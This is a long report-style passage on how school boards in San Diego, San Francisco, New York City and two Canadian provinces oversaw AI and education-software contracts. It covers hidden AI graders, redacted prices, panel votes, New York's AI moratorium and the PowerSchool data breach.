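Writable runs on ChatGPT. When a student submits an essay online, a grader of this kind typically sends it to the language model with the assignment and the marking criteria. The model returns comments and a suggested grade, which the teacher can accept, change or ignore. Wrong suggestions therefore matter more when teachers check them less often.

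Jen Roberts, an English teacher at Point Loma High School, used Writable throughout the 2023–24 school year. She credits it with making her students better writers, mainly because it saved her time and let her assign more writing. She also told CalMatters that it sometimes gave students the wrong grade. She spot-checks its feedback and looks it up when she is worried about a particular student. That is a sensible use of her time, but a wrong grade for a student she isn't worried about will probably go uncorrected.

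After the story broke, a district spokesperson promised "an increased effort to inform board members" of relevant details in future contracts, according to The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*. He did not announce a rule, a deadline or a person responsible. Staff also began forming a task force to write an AI policy and expected a proposal by early 2025, but the work took longer. aiEDU's *San Diego schools navigate the AI revolution*, an account by a nonprofit that advises schools on AI, describes draft guidelines and a board policy still in preparation, both meant for the 2026–27 school year. KPBS's *How a San Diego English teacher is using AI in her classroom* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Roberts was teaching with a different AI tool, Brisk Boost, whose chatbot questions students about what they are reading.

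In June 2026 the board unanimously passed a resolution that is mostly about limiting screens but also affects AI. Voice of San Diego reports that a new committee has until the end of the 2026–27 school year to propose policies ensuring that software containing AI is "district-approved." Barrera told the Times of San Diego that the board will have the final say on big recommendations that would change district policy. How much the policies help the board oversee AI depends largely on who approves the software. Staff chose Writable in 2023, so the board would have learned nothing from a rule requiring only staff approval.

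The board still votes on consent items as a group. San Diego Unified's *Board Action Summary 7/14/26 Regular Meeting* (2026) shows a single "yes" for all 29 items on the superintendent's consent agenda. The 2024 promise may have led staff to write fuller descriptions, but neither it nor the resolution, as reported, requires them to mark items that contain AI.

### San Francisco: an order form with the price blacked out

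The San Francisco district's technology service officer signed the ChatGPT order on January 22, 2026. OpenAI's head of education countersigned it four days later, and its one-year term began on February 2. The board was due to vote on February 10, eight days after the term began.

SFUSD's *2026 Meeting Documents* (2026), the district's draft agendas, list the OpenAI agreement as item 38, a "Retroactive Agreement," between a Salesforce contract amendment and an agreement for a speech pathology intern. Staff marked it as having no fiscal impact. They wrote that OpenAI would not train its language models on district data, and that the district would join an "Early Access Cohort" to receive training and work with other districts toward a comprehensive AI policy. San Francisco would thus have adopted the product before writing its rules, and the seller would have helped with them.

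The district's own procedures should have raised questions about this contract. The board reserves its consent agenda for routine items and items nobody expects it to discuss. Services are not supposed to start before the board approves a contract. Staff must list retroactive contracts above roughly $114,800 separately and explain why they are late and how they will prevent future delays. This contract had no stated cost, so it fell below that threshold, and staff did not explain why it was late.

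The copy that staff attached had the price and a bullet point about the terms blacked out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, traced the redactions to a vote two weeks earlier, on January 27, in which the board let Superintendent Maria Su redact agenda documents until 72 hours before a meeting. Su appears to have used that power here. She had requested the change, saying it would protect the privacy of candidates for executive jobs while their contracts were pending. A rule limited to personal information would have done that without covering a software company's price.

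Board members objected to the redactions on the evening of Monday, February 2, the day the contract took effect. By the next morning, staff had taken the item off the agenda. The district then said the proposal involved no financial cost, without explaining why.

Other buyers' prices show how widely the redacted price could vary. According to San Francisco Public Press' *School District Approves OpenAI Contract Bypassing Board and Raising Student Privacy Concerns*, the school district in San Bernardino, California, agreed in 2024 to pay OpenAI $19 a month per user. At that rate, 12,000 accounts would cost about $2.7 million a year. California State University reportedly paid $15 million for 500,000 users, or $30 each. At that price, San Francisco would pay $360,000. The price may well have been zero, since software companies often give a product away to win a customer. In that case, the board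 needed to know what the district would owe when the free year ended in February 2027.

San Francisco Public Press found that, besides its redactions, the order form left out what staff would use ChatGPT for and whether students could use it. The district did adopt the privacy terms that OpenAI had accepted in San Bernardino, which bar the company from selling student data, training its models on it or using it for targeted advertising, and require it to delete the data when the contract ends. The terms do not specify which records staff may enter.

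The district would not say whether it had opened any accounts or whether the contract would return to the board, but it said it was setting up a "centralized governance framework" for AI. Seven months later, Haney and Barton (2026) reported in *SFUSD has no AI policy. What does that mean for students?* that San Francisco still had no AI policy and that schools were setting their own rules. SFUSD's web page on generative AI warns teachers against uploading student work to plagiarism checkers, but it has the placeholder "insert board policy" where the relevant rule should appear.

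In December 2026 the district blocked Google's AI chatbot and AI search summaries on students' laptops after more than 1,200 parents signed a petition, according to Focal News' *SFUSD Blocks Google AI Search Features on Student Chromebooks* (2026).

### Why members caught one and missed the other

A reader who sees a black bar can tell that something is missing, and roughly what, and can ask why a public agency is hiding a price without knowing anything about language models. In San Diego, the documents listed the services accurately, but nothing in the list would prompt a question from a reader who didn't know what Writable was.

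The comparison is imperfect. San Francisco's item named OpenAI in its title and reached the board while the teachers' union was threatening to strike over demands that included limits on AI. Members had reasons to look closely even without the redaction, but their complaints were about the redacted details, above all the price.

Neither case proves that staff meant to hide anything. Alix Gallagher, of the research center PACE, told The Markup that companies are building AI into many existing products and curriculum contracts, and that other boards besides San Diego's have very probably been surprised to discover it. The staff who bought the English curriculum may have thought of Writable as another teaching aid.

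Bundling also makes it harder for a board to refuse a single product. If members had noticed the grader in 2023, they could not simply have voted it down, because the same contract paid for the online curriculum and the teachers' training. They would have had to send the whole package back or ask staff to renegotiate it, and nobody has established what the grader cost on its own.

### AI that arrives without a vote

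Vendors keep changing their products after a board approves the contracts. When Voice of San Diego asked which AI programs the district used, a spokesperson said it would be hard to provide a full list but identified at least eight. None of the eight had AI features, or at least none marketed as AI, until the previous year. Even a board that had read every contract closely would have approved these programs before the vendors added or advertised the AI.

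Staff can miss these changes too. The schools in Bend, Oregon, pay about $64,000 a year for MagicSchool, a set of AI tools that included Raina, a chatbot with a cartoon character's face. Parents protested against Raina at a board meeting on February 10, 2026. The district's technology director defended students' use of it in interviews with a reporter, who then discovered that MagicSchool had withdrawn the student version on January 28. Baires (2026) reports in *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* that the company had announced the change in a newsletter. Here the vendor had removed a feature that it agreed was risky. If it had added one the same way, the director might have been just as slow to find out, and the board would have depended on him.

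Low prices can also keep AI contracts from reaching a board vote. The school board in Portland, Oregon, normally votes only on contracts above $150,000. Last school year the district tried two AI reading programs, which cost $5,160 and $149,000 according to Willamette Week's *Students Want the Portland School District's Climate Policy to Confront Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second was $1,000 under the threshold. That may be a coincidence, but price is a poor guide to how much a program affects students.

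### Re-marking a sample of essays

Once San Diego's board members knew that software was suggesting grades, they could have checked it without understanding how a language model works. A board can direct staff to pick a random sample of all the essays the software has graded and have teachers regrade them without seeing the original grades.

Suppose 5 percent of the grades are wrong. The chance that 59 randomly drawn essays all have correct grades is then 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05, so a sample of 59 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the teachers find none, the board can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. For other error rates, the sample needed for the same chance is roughly 3 divided by the rate, or about 300 essays for 1 percent and 30 for 10 percent. At ten minutes an essay, two teachers could each mark all 59 in about ten hours, and their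 time would cost little compared with an $83,000 contract.

The sample has to be random because Roberts mostly checks students she is worried about, which reveals little about everyone else's grades. The board also has to define a wrong grade in advance, perhaps as one a full letter away from both teachers' grades. Without a second marker, the board could mistake ordinary disagreement between teachers for a fault in the software.

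A small sample can reveal errors but gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the teachers find three wrong grades among 59 essays, the true rate could be from about 1 to 14 percent. Estimating a rate of around 5 percent to within two percentage points would take more than 450 essays.

A sample of 59 also doesn't show which students the errors affect. The teacher in the Stateline article saw an AI tool penalize students who were still learning English. If these students write one essay in ten, and the grader gets a quarter of their essays wrong and everyone else's right, the overall error rate is only 2.5 percent, and a sample of 59 has a 22 percent chance of containing no errors. One or two errors would be too few to reveal a pattern. Eleven essays drawn at random from those students alone would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. A board therefore has to name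 the groups it is worried about before staff draw the sample.

The results also apply only to the version that graded the essays. Stephen Aguilar, who studies AI in education at the University of Southern California, told The Markup that different versions of a model can produce different results, so districts need to keep evaluating them. Re-marking cannot answer Barrera's question of whether students who write with AI's help become worse writers and thinkers. That would require comparing them with similar students who do not use AI.

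### Agenda rules for AI items

The simplest remedy for bundling is an AI label on the agenda. For nearly every item, San Francisco's staff already state whether it has a fiscal impact, and they could also state whether any part of the purchase uses AI and for what. Staff may not know, so the contract should require the vendor to tell them in writing and hold the vendor responsible if the statement is false.

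A stricter rule would keep AI off the consent agenda altogether. Portland's school board moved partway toward such a rule on June 23, 2026, when it voted unanimously to require advance authorization of every generative AI contract, whatever its price, until it adopts an AI policy. Willamette Week's *School Board Pauses Generative Artificial Intelligence in PPS* (2026) reports that staff also had 120 days to deliver an inventory of the AI in use, including contracts, costs and the data vendors receive. Some members objected to making policy through a budget amendment, and the vice chair warned that decisions made on the dais can exclude the people they affect.

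Portland's rule closes the price loophole but, as reported, still lets the board authorize a contract on the consent agenda. It also covers only AI that generates text, images or other content, so it would apply to Writable's comments but probably not to a program that predicts which students will drop out.

So much school software now includes some AI that discussing every AI product would soon overwhelm a part-time board. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told The Markup that some uses, such as grading and dropout prediction, deserve a high-risk label. A board could label every AI item and discuss only the high-risk ones. Anaheim's high school district said in 2024 that it might consider high-risk labels for uses like grading. Its superintendent, who had hosted a national summit on AI, did not know whether his teachers were using it to grade.

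Labels work only when there is an agenda item to attach them to, so they miss AI features added later. To cover those, the contract has to require the vendor to notify a named official before adding AI and to leave the feature off until the district agrees. Staff can then report the changes to the board on a fixed date. Portland and Los Angeles have instead ordered one-time reviews of what they already have. The Los Angeles resolution calls for a public report on all existing classroom technology contracts, according to L.A. Unified. San Diego's eight programs suggest that a one-time list would quickly go out of date.

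## New York City: a lay panel that voted AI contracts down

New York City's school board, the Panel for Educational Policy, has refused AI contracts that staff and vendors wanted. Between December 2024 and April 2026, four products that reporters or campaigners described as AI failed to win its approval. Its members had little help judging them. Greg Faulkner, the chairman at the time, told a meeting on April 29, 2026, that he was a "baby boomer" with a limited understanding of AI. He said afterwards that the panel had received no briefings on AI research, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*.

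### Who sits on the panel

The panel has 24 voting members, all volunteers, who decide on major policies and contracts for the country's largest school system. The mayor appoints 13, and borough presidents and parent leaders choose ten. State officials nominate three people for chair, and the mayor picks one (Zimmer, 2026, *Here's the Queens civic leader just tapped by Zohran Mamdani*).

The panel is therefore a lay body but not an elected one. The mayor appoints most of its members and also the chancellor, who runs the city's Education Department and brings contracts to the panel for approval. School board members in Los Angeles and San Diego, by contrast, answer to voters and help hire the superintendent. One would expect the panel to be the weaker overseer, and Zimmer reports that many observers have long considered it a rubber stamp.

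State law has weakened the mayor's control of the panel since 2022 by giving members fixed one-year terms. The mayor cannot remove them for dissent and can only decline to reappoint them each summer. GovTech's *NYC Schools Advisory Panel Exerts Influence Over School Closures*, a Daily News report, quotes Faulkner as saying that when he joined, the mayor's appointees voted one way and everyone else the other, but now "we talk to each other."

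The panel's record is weak evidence of how an elected board would vote. An elected member who blocks a popular tool may lose the next election, while a panel member risks only an unpaid post. The panel also can't dismiss the chancellor, so voting down contracts is one of its few means of pressure. But the information gap and the consequences of refusing a contract are much the same however members are chosen.

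A contract needs 13 votes, a majority of all 24 seats, so an absence, an abstention or an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against. A mayor who relies only on the 13 mayoral appointees needs all of them to vote yes. If each attended nine meetings in ten, all 13 would be present about one time in four (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Many of the panel's refusals are failures to reach 13 votes, and some contracts have failed with more votes for than against.

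Technical knowledge does not seem to be a major factor in appointments to the panel. In July 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named a consultant who used to direct policy in the department's early childhood division and a Bronx community leader who had sat on the panel before (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). Both know the schools well, but that is different from technical expertise.

### The comptroller and the reading tutor

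In December 2024 the department asked the panel to approve $1.9 million for an AI reading tutor from EPS Learning, a Maryland company. The software listens to a child read aloud and immediately responds with feedback and short exercises. Staff also planned to use it to screen children for dyslexia risk. The day before the vote, Comptroller Brad Lander, the city's elected financial watchdog, objected that the department first needed clearer policies and privacy safeguards.

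On the morning of the vote, a department spokesperson called Lander's statement "knee-jerk" and accused him of skipping basic research. Two hours later the department withdrew the proposal, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor*.

Lander was running for mayor and stood to gain from a public fight about AI and children, so the panel had reason to discount his advice. But his main point, that the department had no citywide policy on AI in classrooms, did not depend on his motives, because any member could confirm it by asking to see the policy. His objection gave the panel a good reason to wait but no evidence about the tutor, which he had not tested. He did not claim to know how well it understood a struggling reader.

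Faulkner objected more specifically that the city had not clearly shown the program worked in the schools already using it. The company had previously counted 46,000 students using it in 162 city schools.

The department could have tested whether the tutor improved reading. Comparing those 162 schools with the rest would be misleading, because principals who choose a reading tutor probably have more struggling readers. But $1.9 million comes to only about $1,200 for each of the city's 1,600 schools, so staff could have drawn lots among the schools that wanted the tutor and compared reading scores at those that did and did not get it. Chance would then determine the two groups, as ballot order did in Shi and Singleton's study. A lottery in January 2025 would have produced spring scores before the proposal came back that October.

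Meanwhile, the tutor kept spreading. A spokesperson for Amira, as the tutor is called, said in September 2026 that 222 schools were using it, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Many of these schools probably got it through smaller purchases, which principals can make directly from a vendor without a citywide contract. The panel's refusal to approve the large contract did not affect those purchases.

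### A losing bidder's plea

In March 2025 the panel considered $517 million in contracts for network equipment over five years. The contracts did not involve AI, but the panel heard from an unusual source minutes before the vote. Ron Gill of ConvergeOne, one of nine losing bidders, argued that the city had made "easily identifiable mistakes" in passing over his firm and asked members to wait. ConvergeOne had bid about $119 million less than the winning proposal. The contracts got ten votes and failed, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending*.

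A competitor can be a valuable source for a lay board because it knows what the equipment should cost, has a reason to read the bidding documents closely, and is independent of the winning vendor. In Los Angeles, the board might have learned more from a rival's account of the AllHere bidding than from the staff report. But a losing bidder gains from delay whether or not its complaint is justified. The department had dismissed ConvergeOne's protest for lack of evidence and ruled its bid incomplete, and a bid may well be cheaper because parts are missing.

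Members could confirm the difference in price, but they had no time to check the alleged mistakes. Naveed Hasan, a parent-elected member who abstained, said that people make statements "that are new to us while we're sitting there," before the panel can ask officials to respond. Dan Weisberg, then first deputy chancellor, warned that if the panel departed from procedure for one losing bidder, it would struggle to refuse the next. Faulkner, who had voted for the contracts, agreed and told Chalkbeat that the panel had "opened the door for others to do the same thing."

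The panel could learn from rival bidders without being surprised by them. A week before the vote, staff could attach every losing bidder's written protest to the agenda, along with the staff's response and a list of the prices. ConvergeOne had already complained in writing, so this would have taken staff little work. Members would still have to judge a dispute between two interested parties, but they would see both sides in advance and could ask each the same question.

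### Parent groups and the votes of 2025 and 2026

The reading tutor came back in October 2025, along with two other products, Lumi and Kiddom. None won approval, according to Haimson (2025), *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night*. Leonie Haimson runs the advocacy group Class Size Matters and had urged the panel to vote no. She writes that the tutor had been "withdrawn or turned down for the third time," so it is unclear from her account how often members voted on it.

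A withdrawal can amount to a refusal by the panel. Hasan told the Daily News that the department generally does not leave a proposal on the agenda when it knows it lacks the votes. In April 2026, the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, withdrew another proposal, for an AI-focused high school, days before the panel was due to vote. Faulkner said it had "almost no support" among members. Samuels said he needed more time to listen to families, and Mamdani denied that the vote count was the reason. When staff withdraw an item, members don't have to put their reasons on record, and the department can bring it back later.

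Haimson also told the panel why she thought it lacked information. The chancellor had appointed her to a working group on AI, which asked for a list of the AI products in use and their privacy policies. She said an official refused, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors. Her account is the only evidence of that refusal, but in September 2026 the department also declined to release a survey of schools' AI use and did not name the products it was restricting.

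More than 100 people spoke at the nearly seven-hour meeting on April 29, 2026, most of them against any AI in the classroom. The panel voted on 30 contracts, three of them for educational technology, and rejected only one, for Age of Learning, a program for children from prekindergarten to second grade. A company representative told members that teachers could turn the software off at any point. *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (NYC Public School Parents, 2026), also by Haimson, reports that three people from the company, including its owner, came to defend the program.

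Members could not easily tell whether Age of Learning used AI. Chalkbeat described it as AI-based software. According to Haimson, the contract document stated that "this contract contains no AI products" and then described an optional feature that used AI to make recommendations from "de-identified" student assessments. She told the panel she did not see how a product could personalize recommendations without the vendor knowing who the students were.

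A vendor can, in principle, tailor exercises to a child without knowing the child's name. The school gives each child a random code and keeps the list that matches codes to names. The vendor sees that student 4071 confuses "b" and "d" and recommends an exercise, and only the teacher knows that the student is Maya. Haimson's objection was mistaken as a general point, but it led to a good question about who holds the list and whether the vendor can work out names from the other data it receives. A panel member could have asked the three company representatives in the room.

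Lupia's model of advice applies to campaigners as much as to salespeople. A speaker who opposes all AI will say "worse" about any product, so that verdict alone does not help a panel member judge a particular program. The parents gave the panel more specific help by finding a line in a contract, reporting which tools their children were using, and pressing for independent security audits and peer-reviewed research. They also told the panel what many families wanted, which a lay body has good reason to weigh even when it doesn't affect whether a product works.

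The families who come to a seven-hour meeting are not representative of the city. Lisa Marks, a Manhattan parent who would have considered the AI high school for her seventh grader, told the Daily News that having the option "would've been really great," but nobody counted how many parents agreed with her.

Hasan, whom Chalkbeat calls the panel's de facto technology expert, had supported the AI high school. At the April meeting he backed a two-year moratorium, saying the city needed more time to deal with data privacy and concerns about learning. His earlier support made his opposition more informative to members than a lifelong opponent's would have been. They could also question him at length, since he was a colleague. But he was one volunteer with no means of testing software, and his reasons that night concerned the city's general readiness rather than Age of Learning.

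At the same meeting, the panel approved a $500,000 contract with the test-preparation company Kaplan, which had recently added AI features to its digital products. Several speakers pointed to a data breach at Kaplan that had affected 1.4 million people in seven states. So the panel rejected a program whose contract disclaimed AI and accepted one from a company with AI features and a known data breach. The children's ages may explain the difference, since a parent may reasonably accept for a 17-year-old what she would refuse for a four-year-old. But no one had given members an assessment comparing the risks of the two programs.

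### The Oracle vote and the charge of fear

In late August 2026, a month after Mamdani appointed most of its members, the panel rejected a $1.65 million contract with the software company Oracle. Nine members voted for it, four short of the 13 votes it needed, while six voted against and two abstained. The contract supports a help center for the department's more than 150,000 employees and another that takes about 1,000 calls a day about enrollment, buses and special education. Officials said no AI tools were attached to it, but Chalkbeat attributed the defeat to skepticism about data privacy and AI spending.

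In March, announcing the city's first AI guidance, Samuels said the schools could not "allow our fear to make us paralyzed," Gothamist reported. He was not talking about the panel, but the Oracle vote is the strongest reason to accuse it of the same thing. If staff were right, members blocked two call centers just before the school year because the word "Oracle" made them think of AI. The price was also small, about one dollar in every 8,000 the department spends on outside contracts.

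Members had some grounds for distrust. The claim that no AI was attached came from the staff who wanted the contract. Four months earlier, the panel had read that another contract contained no AI products, and then read a description of an AI feature in it. In San Diego, vendors had added AI to their software, or started advertising AI in it, after the board approved the contracts. Doubts about Oracle concerned both AI and how a company handles data.

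These reasons justify asking for a written commitment more than they justify voting no. The panel could have asked staff to add a contract term that barred Oracle from introducing AI without the panel's consent, with a penalty for breaking it. The charge that the panel acted out of fear is weaker for its votes on classroom products. Faulkner complained in 2024 that nobody had shown the reading tutor worked, and the department still does not review tools for effectiveness. A board is entitled to reject a product if it asks for evidence of results and gets none, whatever the mood of the audience.

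### When the system is already running

The panel reversed itself on September 30, 2026. Zimmerman (2026), in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*, reports that the Oracle extension passed by 16 votes to four after officials warned that losing it could disrupt "mission critical" systems. Some members backed it reluctantly, and two of the mayor's appointees abstained. Higher attendance may account for part of the change, because absences count against a contract and 22 members took part, up from 17.

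The warning about disruption would have been just as persuasive to a panel of software engineers. A panel should refuse a new product when it expects the harm to exceed the benefit. If the system is already running, refusing it also causes disruption, so the panel should refuse only when the expected harm exceeds the benefit and the disruption combined. A system with faults serious enough to rule out a new purchase can therefore be renewed every time.

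Staff have some control over D because they decide when a contract comes to a vote. A school bus call center, for example, is especially hard to replace in late August, just before school starts. If finding and installing a new supplier takes nine months, the panel can refuse a contract at the ordinary cost of changing suppliers when it votes nine months before the old one ends, but in the final weeks it must choose between approval and a breakdown in service. The panel also depended on department staff for the estimate of D, as it did for the assurance about AI.

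An extension can give staff time to find a replacement, but it is useful only if the panel orders them to look for one and report by a fixed date. Otherwise the panel will hear the same argument at the next renewal, when employees will be even more used to the system.

The panel has had the same trouble with school buses, which are easier to understand than AI. In October 2025, by Haimson's account, it passed a resolution against renewing the bus companies' contracts for five more years, after 45 years of unreliable service. An agreement with the companies then averted a shutdown, and before the end of the year the panel voted to extend the contracts. Randi Levine of Advocates for Children of New York, a nonprofit that hears constant complaints about the buses, objected to extending the contracts "again and again."

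Software contracts follow a similar pattern. On October 28, 2026, the panel extended a contract with PowerSchool for a system that reports absent teachers. A breach at the company had earlier exposed the records of thousands of New York City students. *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* (Haimson, 2026) attributes the extension to the mayor's appointees.

AI tools for students are usually easier to drop than a payroll or staffing system, because teachers can go back to books. But 46,000 children were using the reading tutor before the panel was first due to vote on it. Lander's office did not answer when asked whether their schools should stop using it.

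### The moratorium and the list of 38 tools

On September 2, 2026, eight days before classes began, Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use directly, from programs for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the city's total, according to the New York City Mayor's Office. High schools may use some tools under limits. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons and translate, but not to grade. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need.

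The panel's refusals probably added to the pressure for the policy, but others pressed harder for it. In *NYC's DOE AI Ban*, an analysis from the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) credits organized parents, who had found that the March guidance restricted nothing. In June, 29 of the 51 elected City Council members had signed a letter on the same subject (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026). Richard Buery, head of the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, called a blanket ban through middle school the wrong decision because educators were already using AI tools to give students faster feedback.

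A single rule covers more than a vote on one contract because it applies to tools that principals bought on their own. The department also froze new education purchases for nearly two months. When it lifted the freeze, it added a review by its technology, legal and contracts teams for any software request under $25,000. These reviewers are staff, so the panel still does not see the small purchases.

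The mayor said the city would discontinue more than 38 programs or disable their AI features, but he did not name them. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the list on October 23, after more than a month of requests. It includes widely used reading and math curricula, assessment tools and a chatbot the department had developed itself. The reporters contacted the companies behind all 38 products. Several said that their products did not contain the kind of AI the policy prohibits and that they did not know why the city had flagged them. A few had already switched off the AI and received permission to continue.

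The department replied that it was restricting features, not necessarily whole products, and was working with companies to find out whether they could disable those features. It had announced the list in September and was still settling such questions in late October. There was also confusion about Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, the publisher whose contract brought an AI grader into San Diego's schools unnoticed. A mayoral adviser said the AI in the digital version of its reading curriculum would be turned off, but the company said the curriculum had no AI that students use.

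Both sides may have been sincere, because generative programs can be hard to tell from an older kind of teaching program. The older kind scores a child's answer and chooses the next exercise or message from a set that people wrote in advance. A generative program composes a new message each time. Either could display "Good try! Look at the first letter again." The policy covers only generative programs, so a company can truthfully say that its program adapts to each child and still be outside the ban.

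A lay panel could check such a claim without reading any code. A vendor whose program only chooses from prepared messages can hand over the complete list. Staff then record a few hundred responses during ordinary lessons and look each one up. Any message not on the list needs an explanation, though a clerk can allow for messages with blanks for a child's name or score. The test does not show whether the messages are any good, and a vendor could still add a generative feature later.

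The rule also leaves out systems that are not generative. Speakers at the April meeting complained about digital hall passes, used in 150 schools, that record students' bathroom trips. An expert quoted by Education Week (2026) expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which someone finds generative features in a tool that nobody had singled out. The same article reports the view that restrictions push companies to remove their most problematic features. The handful of companies that switched off their AI support that view.

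Mamdani conceded that enforcement depends mainly on teachers and principals. Officials also admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools use. After a hearing on AI and data security, the New York City Council noted that schools might still be using software the department had never vetted.

That vetting does not cover most of what the panel has asked about. New York City Public Schools says its review checks data privacy and security, and that it intends to build the capacity to examine bias, equity and effectiveness. Vendors must explain what data they collect and how they protect it. Even on privacy, the department's record is poor, judging by the headlines that Class Size Matters' *News clips* collects about a May 2026 state audit. Staff can look up approved tools on a portal that requires an employee login, while the department directs parents to their school's principal.

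### The high school pilots

The department approved five generative tools for high schools: Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools. Up to 50,000 students, about 17 percent of the city's high schoolers, may take part, and each student may use only one tool. These limits make the pilots a good opportunity to gather evidence that the vendors do not control. The department is developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan."

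The effects may be too small to detect. The department expects students to use Quill, a writing program, for 15 minutes a week, or about nine hours over a 36-week school year. Suppose that raises writing scores by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain, an evaluator needs about 6,300 students who use Quill and as many similar students who don't. (The formula for each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05².) The number is considerably higher because students in the same school tend to resemble one another. If the five tools shared the 50,000 places equally, each would have 10,000 students. A study that finds no measurable effect might therefore simply have been too small.

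The comparison group matters as much as the numbers. Any high school may apply, and the department reviews each application individually, so the schools that get a tool may be the ones with the most enthusiastic teachers. If more schools apply than the cap allows, staff could draw lots among the acceptable applicants. The panel can ask for a lottery without a statistician's help, and it can also ask before the year starts what result would lead the department to drop a tool.

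The department is also forming a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, educators, parents, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts to advise it. Haimson says the earlier working group was "sidelined" and could not get a list of products, so the new one will need a right to see documents. The coalition's recommendations are due in April 2027, before the pilots' first school year ends.

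## Ontario and Alberta: the PowerSchool breach and shared contracts

In December 2024 a hacker used one stolen password to copy the records of schoolchildren and teachers across North America from PowerSchool, an American company. Its main product is a student information system, the central database where a school district keeps enrollment, grades, health and family records. The theft affected about 5.2 million people in Canada, where the privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta investigated how school boards had supervised the company.

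AI played no part in the breach, but the case is relevant because the same boards have to supervise AI vendors with the same staff and the same kinds of contract. A database is easier to supervise than an AI system. Data security has published standards and professional auditors, and many of the important questions have a yes or no answer, such as whether a technician needs more than a password to log in. A board can't ask for a similar certification that a tutoring program gives good advice.

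### From a stolen password to a ransom demand

The fullest accounts are *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), by Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC), and *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by its Alberta counterpart, the OIPC.

PowerSchool ran a support website called PowerSource, where school staff asked for help and the company's technicians connected to school databases to fix problems. A technician could connect to a database only if its remote maintenance support setting was on. On many databases it was always on, so a single technician's account gave access to the records of many boards.

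On December 19 the hacker logged in to PowerSource with the user name and password of a subcontractor who did technical support from outside the United States. PowerSchool's experts could not work out how the hacker got them. The databases had multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. PowerSchool had not designed the old PowerSource portal to support it, so the password was enough. Once in the portal, the hacker could see which databases allowed maintenance and log in to each with the same password. A script then copied two tables from each database, one of students and one of teachers.

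Somebody had already used the same password to enter PowerSource between August 16 and September 17. PowerSchool had not kept its logs long enough to show whether that person took any records. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends keeping security logs for at least six months, and critical ones for 13 months. PowerSchool had a security team watching its systems around the clock, but the company discovered the theft only when the hacker emailed a ransom demand on December 28. It shut the hacker out the next day and told the school boards on January 7.

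Many contracts required faster notice than the ten days PowerSchool took. The Alberta agreements gave it 72 hours to report access by an outsider. The company argued that ten days was reasonable because it first had to confirm which customers had lost data, but Diane McLeod, Alberta's commissioner, concluded that it had broken the agreement. In Ontario the deadline was 24, 48 or 72 hours depending on the board, and some contracts had none.

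PowerSchool paid the ransom and watched a video that seemed to show the hackers deleting the data. In May 2025 someone used the same data to demand money from the Toronto and Peel school boards, among others. A 19-year-old student in Massachusetts pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence that October.

PowerSchool and the boards disagreed about how sensitive the stolen records were. The company told McLeod that the medical field was for short alerts such as "peanut allergy" and that most schools left it empty or typed "none." One Alberta school body reported entries in that field for 105,884 of its 593,517 student records, or 18 percent. Both accounts could be accurate, but even if many of those entries said "none," the breach probably exposed medical details on tens of thousands of that body's students.

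### What the contracts said and who checked them

The Ontario investigator, Harpreet Bains, examined 20 school boards and the provincial education ministry, which runs schools for children with hearing or vision impairments or severe learning disabilities. She checked each contract for nine kinds of terms that her office expects. Every contract kept ownership of the data with the board and barred PowerSchool from using the data for its own purposes. Some lacked one or more of the other seven, which cover confidential information, legal demands for data, subcontractors, security, deletion, audits and the governing law.

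Several contracts were old, including one from 2011. Some boards had no signed agreement, only a price quote they signed each year that referred to PowerSchool's standard terms. Few contracts set a schedule for deleting records, and Peel's stolen data went back to 1965. *IPC Rules*, the lawyers' summary by Chaudhary, attributes the inconsistency to each board having contracted with PowerSchool separately.

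In Alberta, the breach affected more than 700,000 people, and 33 school bodies, including charter schools, reported it. McLeod thought their agreements looked adequate on paper and would have let the boards meet their legal duties if PowerSchool had done what it promised. The larger problem in both provinces was that almost nobody checked whether it was doing so.

Most of the Ontario institutions told Bains they had no formal system for monitoring PowerSchool, and many said they looked at the contract only when something went wrong with the service. When she asked how they knew the company was secure, many quoted its website. PowerSchool posted audit reports to an online account but did not notify the boards when it did. When the boards asked for the 2024 reports at her request, the company declined to release them without promises of confidentiality, although most contracts gave the boards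 a right to the information. PowerSchool provided the reports after her office stepped in.

McLeod asked the Alberta bodies for their own security policies. Many sent her the PowerSchool contract instead, and four did not answer her questions. Most of the policies she received did not cover outside companies.

The contracts were also stricter on the boards than on PowerSchool in some respects. Many required the boards' employees to take annual security training and use multi-factor authentication where it was available, and allowed PowerSchool to request the training records. PowerSchool promised only "periodic" training for its own staff, and Bains found no matching requirement that its technicians use multi-factor authentication.

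### Audits that missed the support portal

A board that read every audit report would probably have found no warning of the breach. An accounting firm had examined PowerSchool's controls for the year to June 2024, and a testing company had tried to break into its products that spring. Both reviews covered the student database but not PowerSource.

The commissioners disagree about whether a third audit, against the international security standard ISO 27001, covered the PowerSource portal. Bains thought the portal appeared to be within the audit's scope, and the auditors had reported no failures. McLeod concluded that the assessments she reviewed had left the portal out. If Bains is right, auditors approved a portal that let technicians in with only a password.

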